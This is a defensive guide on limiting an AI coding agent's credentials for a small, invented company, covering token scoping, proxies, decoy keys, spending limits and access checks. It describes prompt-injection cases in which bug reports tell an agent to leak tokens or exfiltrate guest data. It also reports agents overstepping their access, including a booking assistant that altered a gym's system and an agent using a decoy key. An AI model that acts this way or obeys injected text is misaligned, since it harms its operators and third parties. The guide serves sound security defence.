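Pinbrook replaces its broad GitHub token with a fine-grained one for the agent's new account. The new token lets the agent read and write code and pull requests in the main repository, but not edit build workflows. This does not fully break the chain from the GitHub token to the production server, because the agent can still edit the tests that the build jobs run, and a changed test might read the publishing token.

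The lead developer therefore moves the publishing token into a GitHub environment that only jobs on the main branch can use. If the agent edits a test on its branch, the job running that test no longer gets the token, and a person must approve every change to the main branch. The agent's token can now be used, at worst, to copy or damage the source code of one repository, so its rating falls from high to medium. For a private repository, the availability of these rules depends on the company's GitHub plan.

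### Replacing a credential without breaking what uses it

When a credential is in use and no outsider has seen it, the team can replace it in four steps:

1. Issue the new credential, with only the permissions its user needs.
2. Switch every program and person that used the old one.
3. Watch the old one until nothing uses it any more.
4. Revoke the old one.

People tend to skip the last step, revoking the old credential, because everything already works by then. Until someone revokes it, the company has two working credentials. Of 2,903 leaked AWS keys for which Truffle Security could see the owner's other keys, 13.7% belonged to an owner who also had a newer key, according to Muncaster. Those owners may have issued a replacement, but the leaked key was still active.

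Tenable's *Reducing the risk from misused AWS IAM user access keys* explains that each AWS user can have two keys at once, and that the owner can deactivate a key before deleting it. A deactivated key stops working but can be switched on again. PostgreSQL allows only one password per login, so the team creates a second login with the permissions the program needs and moves the program to it. `ALTER ROLE old_name NOLOGIN` then blocks new connections with the old login, and the same command with `LOGIN` restores them. Connections already open continue until someone closes them.

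The watching period should be at least as long as the longest interval between runs of any scheduled job. When Pinbrook's lead developer stops using the AWS administrator key herself, the key's last-used date still changes every night because the nightly backup job uses it too. She gives the job a credential that can add backups but can't delete them, and the date stops changing.

She is less patient with the live payment key. She issues a restricted key for the booking system and revokes the old key after seeing no requests with it for a week. On the first of the next month, the script that totals refunds for the accountant stops with an error, because it has its own copy of the old key. Pinbrook loses a quarter of an hour while she issues a read-only key for the script and runs it again.

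That failure was easy to see. A web service usually answers a revoked credential with status code 401 if it can't identify the caller, or 403 if it can but refuses the action. PostgreSQL reports that password authentication failed. However, some programs hide the error, and a backup job that can't log in may just produce no backup. After each revocation, the developer should run every scheduled job once by hand and check its output.

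If something breaks and the old key is only deactivated, she can reactivate it, move the forgotten program to a new credential, and deactivate the old key again. If the old key has been deleted, she issues a new one for the program that failed. She should give the new key only the permissions that program needs, even though copying the old key's settings would be quicker.

If a credential has leaked, the developer should revoke it first and repair whatever breaks afterwards, because an hour's outage usually does less harm than an intruder in the guest database. She should not switch it on again to end the outage. Help Net Security also recommends checking the logs for any keys, accounts or permissions the credential created while it was exposed. Revoking the original key would not have been enough at Barracuda, because the attacker, according to Kjoelen, had left a way back in.

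Even a large company can fail to replace every credential after a theft. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes a June 2026 attack on 73 of Microsoft's repositories. Outside researchers said the attackers had reused credentials stolen in May, which Microsoft had apparently never rotated. Microsoft said only that it had removed some repositories while it investigated, and did not confirm the cause.

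### Keeping a credential away from the agent

Some credentials have to go on working because people need them. The team can keep these from the agent in several ways.

| Method | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule in the agent's settings | The agent opening a listed file with its own file-reading tool | Scripts and other tools that open the same file |
| Separate user account | Reading the developer's private files, saved logins and unlocked SSH keys | Secrets in the project folder and in files that all accounts can read |
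| Container without the secrets | Reading anything outside the folders shared with the container | Secrets in those folders or in the container's environment variables |
| Credential proxy | Reading or leaking the credential itself | Misusing the credential through the proxy |

A deny rule is worth having because it takes a minute to write and prevents many accidental reads. But it is weak protection for a powerful credential, because it relies on the agent's software to block every route to the file. Microsoft found such a gap in an agent that ran in build jobs, where one of the agent's tools could reach secrets hidden from another.

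If the agent runs under a separate user account, the operating system can deny it access to the developer's files. She creates the account on her laptop, without administrator rights, and gives it its own copy of the project. On many systems, other accounts can read ordinary files in her home folder, including old scripts, until she runs `chmod 700 ~`.

A container gives the agent even less to search, but people often undo this for convenience by sharing their whole home folder with it. Sharing Docker's control socket (the connection programs use to send Docker commands) is just as bad, since the agent could use it to start another container with the whole disk attached. On a rented server, the team must also block the internal address where programs request credentials for the server's cloud role.

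A credential proxy is a program that receives the agent's request without the real credential, adds the credential, and forwards the request to the service. The agent sees only the reply, so it has no key to print if an injected instruction tells it to. Thakker notes that when a service accepts only a fixed API key, a proxy is the only way to let the agent use the service without giving it the key.

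### Can a proxy become a confused deputy?

Thakker also raises the main objection to proxies. A proxy that adds credentials to any request the agent makes is a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing records. A stranger puts an instruction in a bug report, the agent follows it and sends a request, and the proxy adds the credentials that authorize it. Worse, if the proxy adds the GitHub token to a request for the stranger's own server, the stranger gets the token.

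Thakker replies that a proxy needs the same limits as anything else with authority, namely a separate identity for each agent, least privilege and a list of allowed destinations. A proxy with these limits checks which agent sent the request and whether the destination is on that agent's list. It then adds only the credential for that destination. Hardy proposed a similar remedy for the compiler, which was to tie the authority to the one file it was meant for.

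The proxy works well against theft. If an injected instruction tells Pinbrook's agent to send the source code to an unknown server, the proxy refuses because the server isn't on the list. But if the instruction is to overwrite a branch on GitHub, the destination is allowed, and the proxy adds the token as usual. Only the token's permissions then limit the damage, so a proxy can't make up for a broad credential.

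The list of approved sites can also allow too much. Thakker notes that public package registries are usually on it because agents need to install software, and that a request to an approved site can carry stolen data in its web address. He recommends an internal copy of the registry, which is realistic for a large company but a lot of upkeep for five people. Pinbrook can instead install the existing packages before the agent starts and require a person to add any new ones.

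A proxy that holds many keys attracts thieves. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon observed in October and November 2026, in which attackers' agents stole model-provider keys from applications exposed to the internet. Hundreds of the targets in the agents' records included gateways and proxies that pool such keys, though Amazon cautioned that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target they listed. The campaign is a reason to keep a team's proxy off the public internet, but it doesn't justify leaving the keys with the agent.

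The proxy must also keep its keys where the agent can't read them. Thakker warns that storing a secret in a vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret. A proxy on the developer's laptop is still useful if the agent runs in a container and the proxy runs outside it, because the agent then can't open the proxy's files. If both run under the same user account with no container, the agent can probably read the keys from the proxy's settings.

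For most small teams, a container is the best place to start. It protects everything in the home folder, including credentials that the search missed. If a team's sandbox software includes a proxy, as Docker's does, the team can switch it on for the credentials the agent keeps. Writing its own proxy would give the team another program to maintain and more keys to protect.

### Credentials that expire

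A short-lived credential is issued for one job and expires by itself, usually within minutes or hours, so a leaked copy soon stops working. Thakker recommends combining short-lived credentials with a proxy, which makes a leak less likely, and having the proxy obtain a fresh credential for each call.

Expiry protects against someone finding an old key. Half of the working AWS keys in Truffle Security's retest were about five years old or older, and none of those would have worked if they had been set to expire within a year. Expiry would not have stopped the agent in Microsoft's five-minute case if the agent had found a fresh one-hour token, but that situation is much less common.

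A program on a cloud server can often do without a stored key. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends managed identities, which let an application authenticate without its developers keeping a secret in the code. AWS roles do a similar job. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*, Amazon also advises customers to keep long-term keys out of application settings. Model providers are less consistent, but Trend Micro's *Check for long term API keys* describes short-term keys for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

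A short-lived access token gives little protection if the agent can also read a long-lived refresh token. Many tools save a refresh token and use it to obtain a new access token whenever the old one expires. An agent that can read the refresh token can do the same for as long as that token lasts. The developer should therefore keep the refresh token outside the container and pass in only the access token.

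Where a service offers only long-lived keys, the team can usually set an expiry date or a reminder to rotate them. Pinbrook gives the agent's GitHub token 30 days. A shorter period would be safer, but the lead developer would have to renew the token by hand more often and might be tempted to choose "no expiry". She replaces her own AWS administrator key with a login that lasts a few hours, and uses it outside the container.

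### Pinbrook's total before and after

Pinbrook runs its agent in a container with access to only the main project folder. The table shows what happens to each credential and its weight in an ordinary coding session. The company and its figures are invented.

| | Credential | What Pinbrook does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model-provider key | Keeps it, with the €400 monthly limit | 2 | 2 |
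| 2 | GitHub token | Replaces it with a token for one repository | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | SSH key to the production server | Keeps it outside the container, for deployments | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | AWS administrator key | Replaces it with a temporary login outside the container | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Production database login | Rotates it and stores the new one only on the server | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | Staging database login | Moves it out of the project folder, for data tasks | 1 | 0 |
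| 7 | Hosting token | Revokes it | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | Package-publishing token | Rotates it and stores the new one in the protected GitHub environment | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | Live payment key | Replaces it with restricted keys outside the container | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | Test payment key | Keeps it | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | Slack token | Revokes it | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | Old AWS key | Revokes it | 3 | 0 |
| | **Total** | | **30** | **5** |

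The agent loses access to nine of the 12 credentials, which removes 24 points, and narrowing the GitHub token removes one more. The total falls from 30 to 5, or by 83%. Putting the GitHub token behind a proxy wouldn't change Pinbrook's total, because the agent could still use the token and it would still count 2 points.

The weights of 3, 2 and 1 are arbitrary, so other weights are worth trying. If high, medium and low ratings count 9, 3 and 1, the total falls by 91%, from 72 + 6 + 2 = 80 to 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. Most of the total disappears with either set of weights because Pinbrook has removed or narrowed all eight high-rated credentials.

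The ratings leave out likelihood, and nobody has measured how often an agent misuses each kind of credential, so the percentages don't show that Pinbrook is 83% or 91% less likely to suffer an accident or a theft. The total also covers only what the agent can reach. An intruder who takes over the lead developer's own account can still use her SSH key, because she moved it away from the agent without disabling it.

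The figure also applies only to coding sessions. During a deployment, the agent has the model-provider key and the SSH key to the production server, which add up to 2 + 3 = 5. That is the same total as in a coding session, although the agent could now delete the live service. With the wider weights, the deployment session totals 12 and the coding session 7, but Pinbrook can see the difference without adding up the ratings, because only the deployment session includes a high-rated credential.

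## Checking that the access is gone and keeping the list current

Pinbrook's total of 5 points is right only if every removal worked. If the lead developer had removed too much, the agent would stop and she would notice. A credential she failed to remove causes no trouble, so she could go on believing it was gone. She will also tend to look where she remembers making changes. A colleague who took no part in the work should therefore check the removals.

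The person checking the access doesn't need to know how a colleague removed it. The colleague provides a list of commands with the result each should produce, and the checker runs them and writes down what appears. If a result differs from the list, the check has failed, even if the colleague has a good explanation. The colleague then corrects the access or the list, and the checker runs the command again.

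He runs four tests:

1. Search again from inside the agent's own environment.
2. Try each forbidden action on a harmless target.
3. Confirm with each issuer that the old keys no longer work.
4. Give the agent a normal task and see whether it finishes.

The search comes first because any credential it finds will also need testing. The normal task comes last because fixing an earlier failure may break something.

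### Searching again and trying the forbidden actions

The colleague opens a terminal inside the agent's container, under the agent's account, and repeats the search of variables, files and saved logins. A search from the lead developer's terminal would find her SSH key, which belongs there, and could miss a variable that is set only in the container. He uses the container the team works in because a fresh one wouldn't include a login that someone saved last week. In a coding session he should find three credentials: the model-provider key, the narrow GitHub token and the test payment key.

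Next he tries what the team's narrowed credentials should no longer allow, using only targets that nobody would miss.

| Forbidden action | Harmless test | Expected refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Read other repositories | Clone an empty private repository made for the test | "Repository not found" |
| Change build workflows | Push a branch containing a workflow file that does nothing | GitHub rejects the push |
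| Log in to the production server | `ssh -o BatchMode=yes -o StrictHostKeyChecking=accept-new USER@SERVER true` | "Permission denied" |
| Delete a backup with the nightly job's credential | Delete an empty file made for the test | "Access Denied" |

A command can also fail for reasons unrelated to permissions. GitHub returns the same error whether the token can't read a private repository or the colleague has mistyped its name. The lead developer should therefore run each command first with a credential that ought to succeed. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a laboratory attack in which AI agents tried 90 times to export protected records and failed each time. All 90 requests went to an address that didn't exist, so the failures were little evidence that the defence worked.

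GitHub checks the token's permissions on every request, whoever sends it. If it refuses a request to clone the forbidden repository, it will also refuse an agent following a stranger's instructions or a thief with a copy of the token, until someone changes the permissions. Asking the agent to clone the repository would be a quicker test, but a refusal would show only that one model declined one wording once. The agent might agree later, after a model update or in response to a cleverly worded bug report.

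Ghifiardi's cloud test separated the two kinds of refusal by giving an attacking program a valid token. The service accepted the token at first but refused it after the program set off an alarm, while a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests.

### Old keys and a normal task

For each revoked credential, the colleague opens the issuer's page and confirms that the key is missing or inactive. An inactive key is acceptable for now, but the list should give a date for deleting it. In Anthropic's console, for example, a team can disable or delete a key, and Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console* warns that deletion is permanent.

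If a copy of the old key survives, the lead developer can also test it with a harmless request. Running `aws sts get-caller-identity` with the AWS key from Pinbrook's Git history should fail with the error `InvalidClientTokenId`. She sends the request from an ordinary terminal outside the container and reads the whole reply, not just the status code.

For the last test, the agent repeats a task whose correct result the team already knows. Pinbrook uses the repaired payment test, and the colleague reads the pull request to confirm that the test ran. Changing credentials often breaks access. According to 1Password's *AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, 38% of respondents in a survey of large firms that the company commissioned reported outages, delays or other disruptions from problems such as expired or revoked credentials.

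### Pinbrook's failed check

Three weeks after the clean-up, the colleague runs the tests again. (The company and the incident are invented.) Inside the container, `gh auth status` should show only the agent's GitHub account, but it also shows the lead developer's, which is now active and has `repo` and `workflow` among its scopes. He tries to clone the empty test repository, and the clone succeeds.

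Nine days earlier, the lead developer had wanted to use the container's terminal to read the log of a failed build. The agent's token didn't give her access to it, so she ran `gh auth login`, approved the login in her browser and read the log. GitHub's command-line tool saved a token as broad as the one she had removed.

This token is dangerous even though Pinbrook has since protected its publishing token, because that protection relies on a person approving every change to the main branch. With both accounts, the agent could open a pull request under its own name and approve it under hers. The token is therefore rated high, and the total for a coding session has risen from 5 to 8.

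She puts it right in this order:

1. She runs `gh auth logout` for her account in the container, which deletes the saved copy but doesn't revoke the token.
2. She revokes the command-line tool's access on GitHub's page of authorised apps. This also ends her login on the laptop, so she signs in again there, outside the container.
3. She looks through the approvals, workflow changes and new keys under her name for the past nine days, and recognises all of them.
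4. She gives the agent's token permission to read build results, so that nobody needs a broader login to see them.
5. She changes the container to start each session with an empty home folder, so that a saved login disappears when the session ends.

The colleague then repeats all four tests. If she had only logged out, she would probably have logged in again when the next build failed.

### Decoy credentials

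These tests show what the agent can reach on the day someone runs them. Between tests, a decoy credential (also called a honeytoken or canary token) can alert its owner when someone uses it. It looks like a real key but gives access to nothing.

The security company Thinkst has offered decoy AWS keys through its free Canarytokens service since 2017, according to its *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025). The team doesn't need an AWS account. If anyone uses the key through AWS, the team gets an alert, though Thinkst's *How do I create an AWS API Key Canarytoken* gives a possible delay of 2 to 30 minutes. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes how an intruder at the software company tested a decoy AWS key and staff contained the intrusion within minutes of the alert.

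A decoy's location matters a great deal. Ghifiardi built a mock service with a debugging page that leaked a real key, and placed decoys elsewhere on the service. In both sessions with decoys, a small language model ignored them, took the real key and exported the records. A later experiment used an even smaller model to compare three versions of the service, with 20 sessions for each version.

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the agent used a decoy and lost access |
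|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

So a decoy works best where a real key used to be. But removing the leak was enough to stop the exports, and the decoy added only detection. These results come from one independent researcher and one invented service, and larger models may behave differently.

Pinbrook puts one decoy AWS key in the lead developer's `~/.aws/credentials`, where the administrator key was, and another in an old settings file in a private repository. Because the two decoys are different, an alert also shows which file someone has read. The key on the laptop has its own profile name, because her ordinary commands would set off a decoy in the default profile. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* also suggests fake tool-server entries. Those belong in an old copy of the configuration file, since an agent might try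 to connect to every server in the current one.

After placing each decoy, she uses it once to make sure the alert arrives. She also marks it as a decoy in the credential record, which the agent can't read.

An alarm proves that someone or something got the decoy key from the file or a copy and used it, but it doesn't prove an attack. A secret scanner that tries out the keys it finds can also cause an alarm, as can the team's own agent. In one of Ghifiardi's runs, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the decoy, used it instead and lost its access. An alarm like that would still be useful at Pinbrook, because it would show that the agent was using credentials nobody gave it.

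The absence of an alert proves much less than an alert does. An intruder may have looked elsewhere, or copied the decoy without trying it. *PHANTOM* (2026), which proposes a way of making decoys more convincing, argues that skilled attackers can recognise a standard decoy by its generic user name and that scanners can be tuned to spot such keys. A decoy AWS key that raises no alert also doesn't show whether someone is using a stolen GitHub token.

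### Spending limits, alerts and last-use dates

Misuse of a model-provider key usually appears on the bill. Three developers in Mexico say someone used their stolen Google key so heavily that their bill, normally $180 a month, grew to about $82,000 in two days (Maruccia, *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*). Even at METR, a research organisation, thieves used a stolen key for three weeks before anyone noticed (METR, 2026).

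A spending alert sends a message and lets requests continue, whereas a hard limit makes them fail. The main model providers now offer limits, but a team usually has to switch them on.

| Provider | Monthly limit | What the team can monitor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For the organisation or one project | Spending alerts, cost by key, and when each key was last used |
| Anthropic | For one workspace, except the default one | Email alerts, and cost by workspace |
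| Google (Gemini API) | For one project | Emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of a Google Cloud limit, and cost by project |
| Mistral | For one workspace, with none set at first | Spending and usage by model |

OpenAI added hard limits on 22 July 2026, cost reporting by key on 4 August and expiry dates for new project keys on 10 September, according to its *Changelog*. Its *API keys* page documents the last-used time. Anthropic's default workspace can't have its own limit, so a team with only that workspace should create another for the agent. Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes a similar limit for each workspace.

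No spending limit takes effect immediately. OpenAI's *Spend limits* says that spending can slightly exceed the set amount. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, say that Google's project caps have a delay of about ten minutes and that the customer pays for the excess. At the Mexican team's average rate, ten minutes would have cost about $285, far less than $82,000.

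Google also offers spending caps through its cloud billing system, but they cover only four services, including the Gemini API. If someone lifts a cap to resume work, it won't stop spending for the rest of the month unless the team raises the amount, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. Whoever lifts a cap should therefore raise the amount straight away.

A team should test its spending limit. In the forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, an OpenAI customer reported that a project with a $1,000 cap had reached $1,800. The complaint predates the hard limits of July and may have another explanation. To test the limit at very little cost, a developer should create a separate project that no customers depend on, set the smallest limit the provider accepts, send requests until the provider refuses them, and note how far the spending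 went over.

Last-use dates also cover credentials that are free to use. They can reveal a key that nobody has used for three months, or one last used at four in the morning. But they don't show who used the key, and a thief's use can go unnoticed when the agent normally uses the same key.

### How access grows back

Pinbrook's broad token returned because the lead developer needed to read one log. Ramnath (2026), in *Remove standing access before AI agents exploit it*, describes the same process over a longer period. An account starts with permission to read a staging database, then gains write permission for a new workflow, a credential for the build system and a key for monitoring production. Each addition is reasonable at the time, but nobody approved the combination. Ramnath writes for 1Password, which sells a product to address this problem, but most developers would recognize the sequence.

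This can easily happen when a team installs a new tool server, which often needs a key. A developer may also paste a key into a file to get past an error and then forget about it. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the security company Token Security, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that a hard-coded key is still the fastest way to "make the demo work".

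Some tools create credentials automatically. Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains that when someone signs in to Claude Code with a developer console account, Anthropic creates an API key for that person.

When a colleague leaves, closing her account may not disable every key she used. Anthropic's personal keys stop working when their owner leaves the organisation, but an older type of key belongs to a workspace and keeps working. The team also needs to change any shared password she knew.

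People also abandon agents without removing their access. Token Security reported in *The Agentic Pulse* (2026) that 65.4% of the "agentic chatbots" it examined (assistants, such as custom GPTs, connected to company systems) had not been used since they were created but still had active access. The company sells controls for this problem, and it says the data came from its customers' systems but not how many chatbots or organisations were included. Its customers are probably larger than Pinbrook, and a coding agent in daily use differs from an abandoned chatbot. The exact percentage is of little use to a small team, but the finding is a good reason to look for old experiments.

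A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 82% of organisations had agents they hadn't known about. It had 418 responses, and Token Security paid for it and helped write the questions, so it isn't independent evidence. A team of five can find out whether it has any unknown agents by asking each person which agents and chatbots they have ever connected to a company account.

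### A schedule for five people

Some events call for a review the same day. The minutes in both tables are estimates for a team like Pinbrook that runs one agent on one laptop.

| Event | What to do | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone leaves | Close their accounts, revoke their keys and rotate the passwords they shared | 60 |
| Someone adds a tool server | Record and rate its credential, then repeat the search and the forbidden actions | 20 |
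| Someone pastes a key into a file or an agent session | Replace the key and revoke the old one | 15 |
| The agent gets a new model | Check again what its permissions allow in combination, and run a normal task | 20 |
| A decoy, a spending alert or a last-use date suggests misuse | Stop the agent, revoke the keys stored in the same place and read the issuers' logs | 60 or more |

The regular checks catch changes that nobody reported.

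| How often | Check | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Search inside the container | 10 |
| Monthly | Try the forbidden actions | 10 |
| Monthly | Read the bills and last-use dates | 10 |
| Quarterly | Search the whole laptop and compare the result with the issuers' lists | 60 |
| Quarterly | Remove agents, accounts and tool servers that nobody uses | 15 |
| Quarterly | Review the damage ratings and task profiles | 20 |
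| Quarterly | Set off each decoy and test a spending limit | 15 |
| Quarterly | Run a normal task | 10 |

Each monthly check takes 30 minutes and each quarterly check takes another two hours, for a total of 14 hours a year. A team with three agents on three laptops should allow nearly three times as long for the searches.

During the monthly check, the colleague also compares each credential's recorded purpose with its recent use. Help Net Security reports that Roy Katmor of Orchid, who proposed the longer inventory, recommends comparing an agent's approved purpose with its observed behaviour. Pinbrook's hosting token would have failed this comparison months before the clean-up.

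Pinbrook puts the checks in the shared calendar with a name beside each date. The five colleagues take turns, and if the person due to check has changed the agent's access since the last check, they swap with someone who hasn't.

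## What the method cannot do for a small team

Pinbrook's monthly checks cover the container in which its agent normally runs. They would miss an agent that a colleague started on his own server. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, started one this way in March 2026, although METR already limited what each researcher could access.

### METR's stolen key

METR sorts its data and credentials into four categories, from least to most sensitive.

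| Category | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that anyone can read |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results from public models, and keys for those models |
| Sensitive model access | Results from private models or with a model's hidden reasoning, and keys for private models or models without their usual safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Business secrets such as training processes, release dates and internal incidents |

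METR keeps the last two categories behind strict barriers and lets researchers use the first two with little friction. The researcher in this case had no access to the last two and was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held a key for METR's public-models account and was open to the internet behind a Google login. The researcher had built the app largely by prompting an AI model, and a fault in it switched off the login check without warning. For several days, anyone who found the server could use the agents.

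METR suspects that the attacker was searching public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked an agent on the server to reveal its key, and added an SSH key to be able to return. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR didn't lose that money because the model's developer had supplied the credits free of charge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The Mexican developers whose stolen Google key was used to run up an $82,000 bill had asked Google for relief but received none by early March, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026).

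The limits on the researcher's access worked. The attacker got a key for models that anyone can pay to use, and METR found no sign that the theft went further. If METR had given every researcher one key for all its models, the attacker could have used its unreleased models.

But those limits did not restrict where the researcher could put the key. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published the month before, describes strong controls on the organisation's own computers and services, including approved devices, central logins, automatic log monitoring and periodic access reviews. The key also worked on a personal server, where METR had none of these controls.

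METR also had no way to set a spending limit on that key. Its staff missed the extra use because they often run very large experiments and were used to odd error messages from model providers. Their usage dashboard didn't show everyone when the provider was rejecting requests for exceeding the rate limit.

Once METR understood what had happened, it revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the server, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. It then tightened its rules on putting credentials on outside machines, began reviewing apps before researchers make them public, and added spending alerts where it could. It has since hired a security lead.

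Pinbrook can't hire a security lead, but it can copy the cheaper changes. A rule that company keys stay on company machines costs nothing, and a colleague can check that a new app requires a login before it goes online. Pinbrook also has an advantage over METR, because its normal use of AI models is small and its provider enforces a €400 monthly limit. A thief spending at the METR attacker's average rate would reach that limit in less than half an hour.

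### Misuse of the credentials a task needs

The agents on the researcher's server needed a model key, so least privilege would not have removed it. A credential proxy would have stopped the attacker from getting the key, but the attacker could still have sent work through the agents until someone closed the server.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, gives an invented example. A company's update agent can write to most of the file system because it has to install security patches. An employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and the company loses the evidence in the logs.

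Pinbrook's agent could do similar harm with only the credentials in its code profile. Suppose a stranger's bug report contains an instruction to add a line to the booking code that sends guests' names to an outside address. A narrower GitHub token would not stop the agent from adding the line, because the agent needs permission to write code and would be using that permission in the ordinary way.

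The team has to catch this kind of misuse after the agent acts but before the damage is done. At Pinbrook, a person reads every change before it reaches the main branch. That person may miss one bad line among 300 good ones, so the agent should make small changes, and the reviewer should check new web addresses and new packages most carefully. Scoping still makes the review easier, because the reviewer only has to check one repository if the agent's token covers only that one.

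### Services that sell narrow access only on dearer plans

Some services offer no suitable narrow credential, and others charge for it. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, is an example. The table combines Supabase's *Pricing* with the role descriptions in its *Access Control*.

| Plan | Price per month | Roles available |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Owner, Administrator, Developer |
| Pro | From $25 | Owner, Administrator, Developer |
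| Team | From $599 | The same, plus read-only access and roles for a single project |
| Enterprise | By agreement | The same, plus custom roles for a single project |

The Developer role can't change a project's settings, but it has full access to the project's contents. A company on the Pro plan that wanted a read-only account for its agent would therefore have to move to the Team plan, which costs another $574 a month, or $6,888 a year. The read-only role can still query every table and read the secrets stored for the project's server functions. The Team plan also adds a log of dashboard activity.

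A small team can get much of the benefit without paying for the upgrade. Every Supabase plan includes a full PostgreSQL database, so the team can create a database login that reads only the tables the team chooses. To limit dashboard access, the team can put staging in a separate Supabase organisation and add the agent's account only to that one, because a role in one organisation gives no access to another. Supabase doesn't charge per member, and a second Pro organisation starts at $25 a month.

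Other hosts have similar restrictions. Replit, which lets people build and host apps in a browser, offers custom permission groups only on its Enterprise plan. Laravel Cloud, which hosts web applications, offers one of two tiers of role control depending on the customer's plan, according to Laravel's *Roles & Permissions*.

Restricting what people can access may also leave tokens unchanged. A Railway customer can switch on access groups, which hide projects from colleagues who don't need them, but according to Railway's *Access groups*, this doesn't change what a token for the whole workspace can reach. A team that paid for such a feature and did nothing else would restrict its staff but leave its agent's token as broad as before.

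If a service offers only an all-or-nothing key, it is usually best to keep that key away from the agent and have a person do the step that needs it. If people have to step in often enough for it to be a nuisance, the team has a reason to change provider. The team may also want to check the available plans again each year. For example, Supabase did not open its single-project roles to the Team plan until April 2025, according to its *Project scoped roles now available in Team plans* (2025).

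### One person with every administrator right

At Pinbrook, the lead developer administers the servers, runs the agent and decides what it may use. In a summary of the joint guidance, reposted by the business site New Business, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to decide who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. At many small companies, one person would have all of these responsibilities.

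This is a problem even if she is careful. She will find her own shortcuts reasonable, as she did when she logged in to GitHub from the agent's container. And if a decoy raises an alert while she is on holiday and nobody else can revoke a key, the alert is of little use.

Pinbrook should give the colleague who checks the agent's access a way to stop the agent and revoke its credentials. This creates another powerful login, which he should keep in a password manager and never use on a machine where an agent runs.

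The two can also divide the most dangerous rights. If the lead developer controls the live database and the colleague controls the backup account, nobody can destroy both by taking over one laptop. This works even in a two-person company where only one person writes code, because the other only needs to know how to keep a password safe and restore a file.

The method does not give a small team an expert second opinion. METR had outside security consultants to check its findings. A company of five might pay for a few hours of such help once a year, and it should use them to review whatever can reach customers' data.

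### Software flaws

A scope restricts access only if the software that enforces it works correctly. METR also had a near miss in May 2026 involving a public website for reading transcripts of its experiments. Visitors could run read-only database queries, limited by default to public data, but a bug made it possible to bypass that limit and read unpublished data.

The database behind the site should have held results only from public models, but someone had accidentally added results from sensitive ones. The bug therefore exposed data that METR had meant to keep behind its strictest barriers. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time and tried this part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. After a warning about the attackers, METR had switched off nearly all its public services, including this one, then switched the site back on a few days later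 without noticing the bug. An independent researcher eventually reported it.

Agents can also exploit flaws in the software they use. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about a customer who used an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The agency doesn't explain how the assistant did this, but the gym presumably didn't mean to let customers do either. If so, the account's official permissions would not have shown that the assistant could do these things.

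Narrow access still reduces the damage from a flaw, because an attacker who gets past one control finds less behind it. METR's bug would have mattered much less if the database had held only what it was supposed to hold. METR now runs its public sites on separate systems from its internal ones, so that a mistake in the public systems can't expose the internal ones. A small team can do the same by giving its public site a database that contains no private data.

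Removing credentials does not replace ordinary maintenance. A team that spends all its security time on credentials and never updates its server leaves attackers an easier way in. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), a one-page sheet from the Australian Signals Directorate, advises small businesses to turn on automatic updates, shut down websites they no longer need and scan any software they write for vulnerabilities.

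### The official guidance and a team of five

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced the joint guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and it contains more than 100 recommended practices. About 40% of these are mainly for companies that build agents. That leaves around 60 for an organisation that only uses agents, far more than a team of five could follow.

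Some of the recommendations work at any size, and others need staff whom a small team doesn't have.

| What the agencies recommend | What Pinbrook can do |
|---|---|
| Only the access a task requires, for only as long as it is necessary | Fixed task profiles and narrow tokens |
| A distinct identity for each agent | A separate account at each service |
| Human approval before high-impact actions | A colleague approves changes to the main branch, and a person carries out deletions |
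| A tested plan for incidents | One page with the names of people who can stop the agent, the keys to revoke and the location of the backup |
| Real-time monitoring by several independent systems | Monthly checks of bills and last-use dates, plus decoys |
| Regular attacks by specialist testers | A colleague tries the forbidden actions |
| Cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged request | Nothing, unless a service does it automatically |

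A small team loses the most in monitoring. The agencies want someone to watch an agent's actions as they happen, but they concede that its logs can be long, repetitive and hard to interpret. Nobody at Pinbrook will read them. A small team has to assume it will notice misuse late, so limiting the possible damage beforehand matters more.

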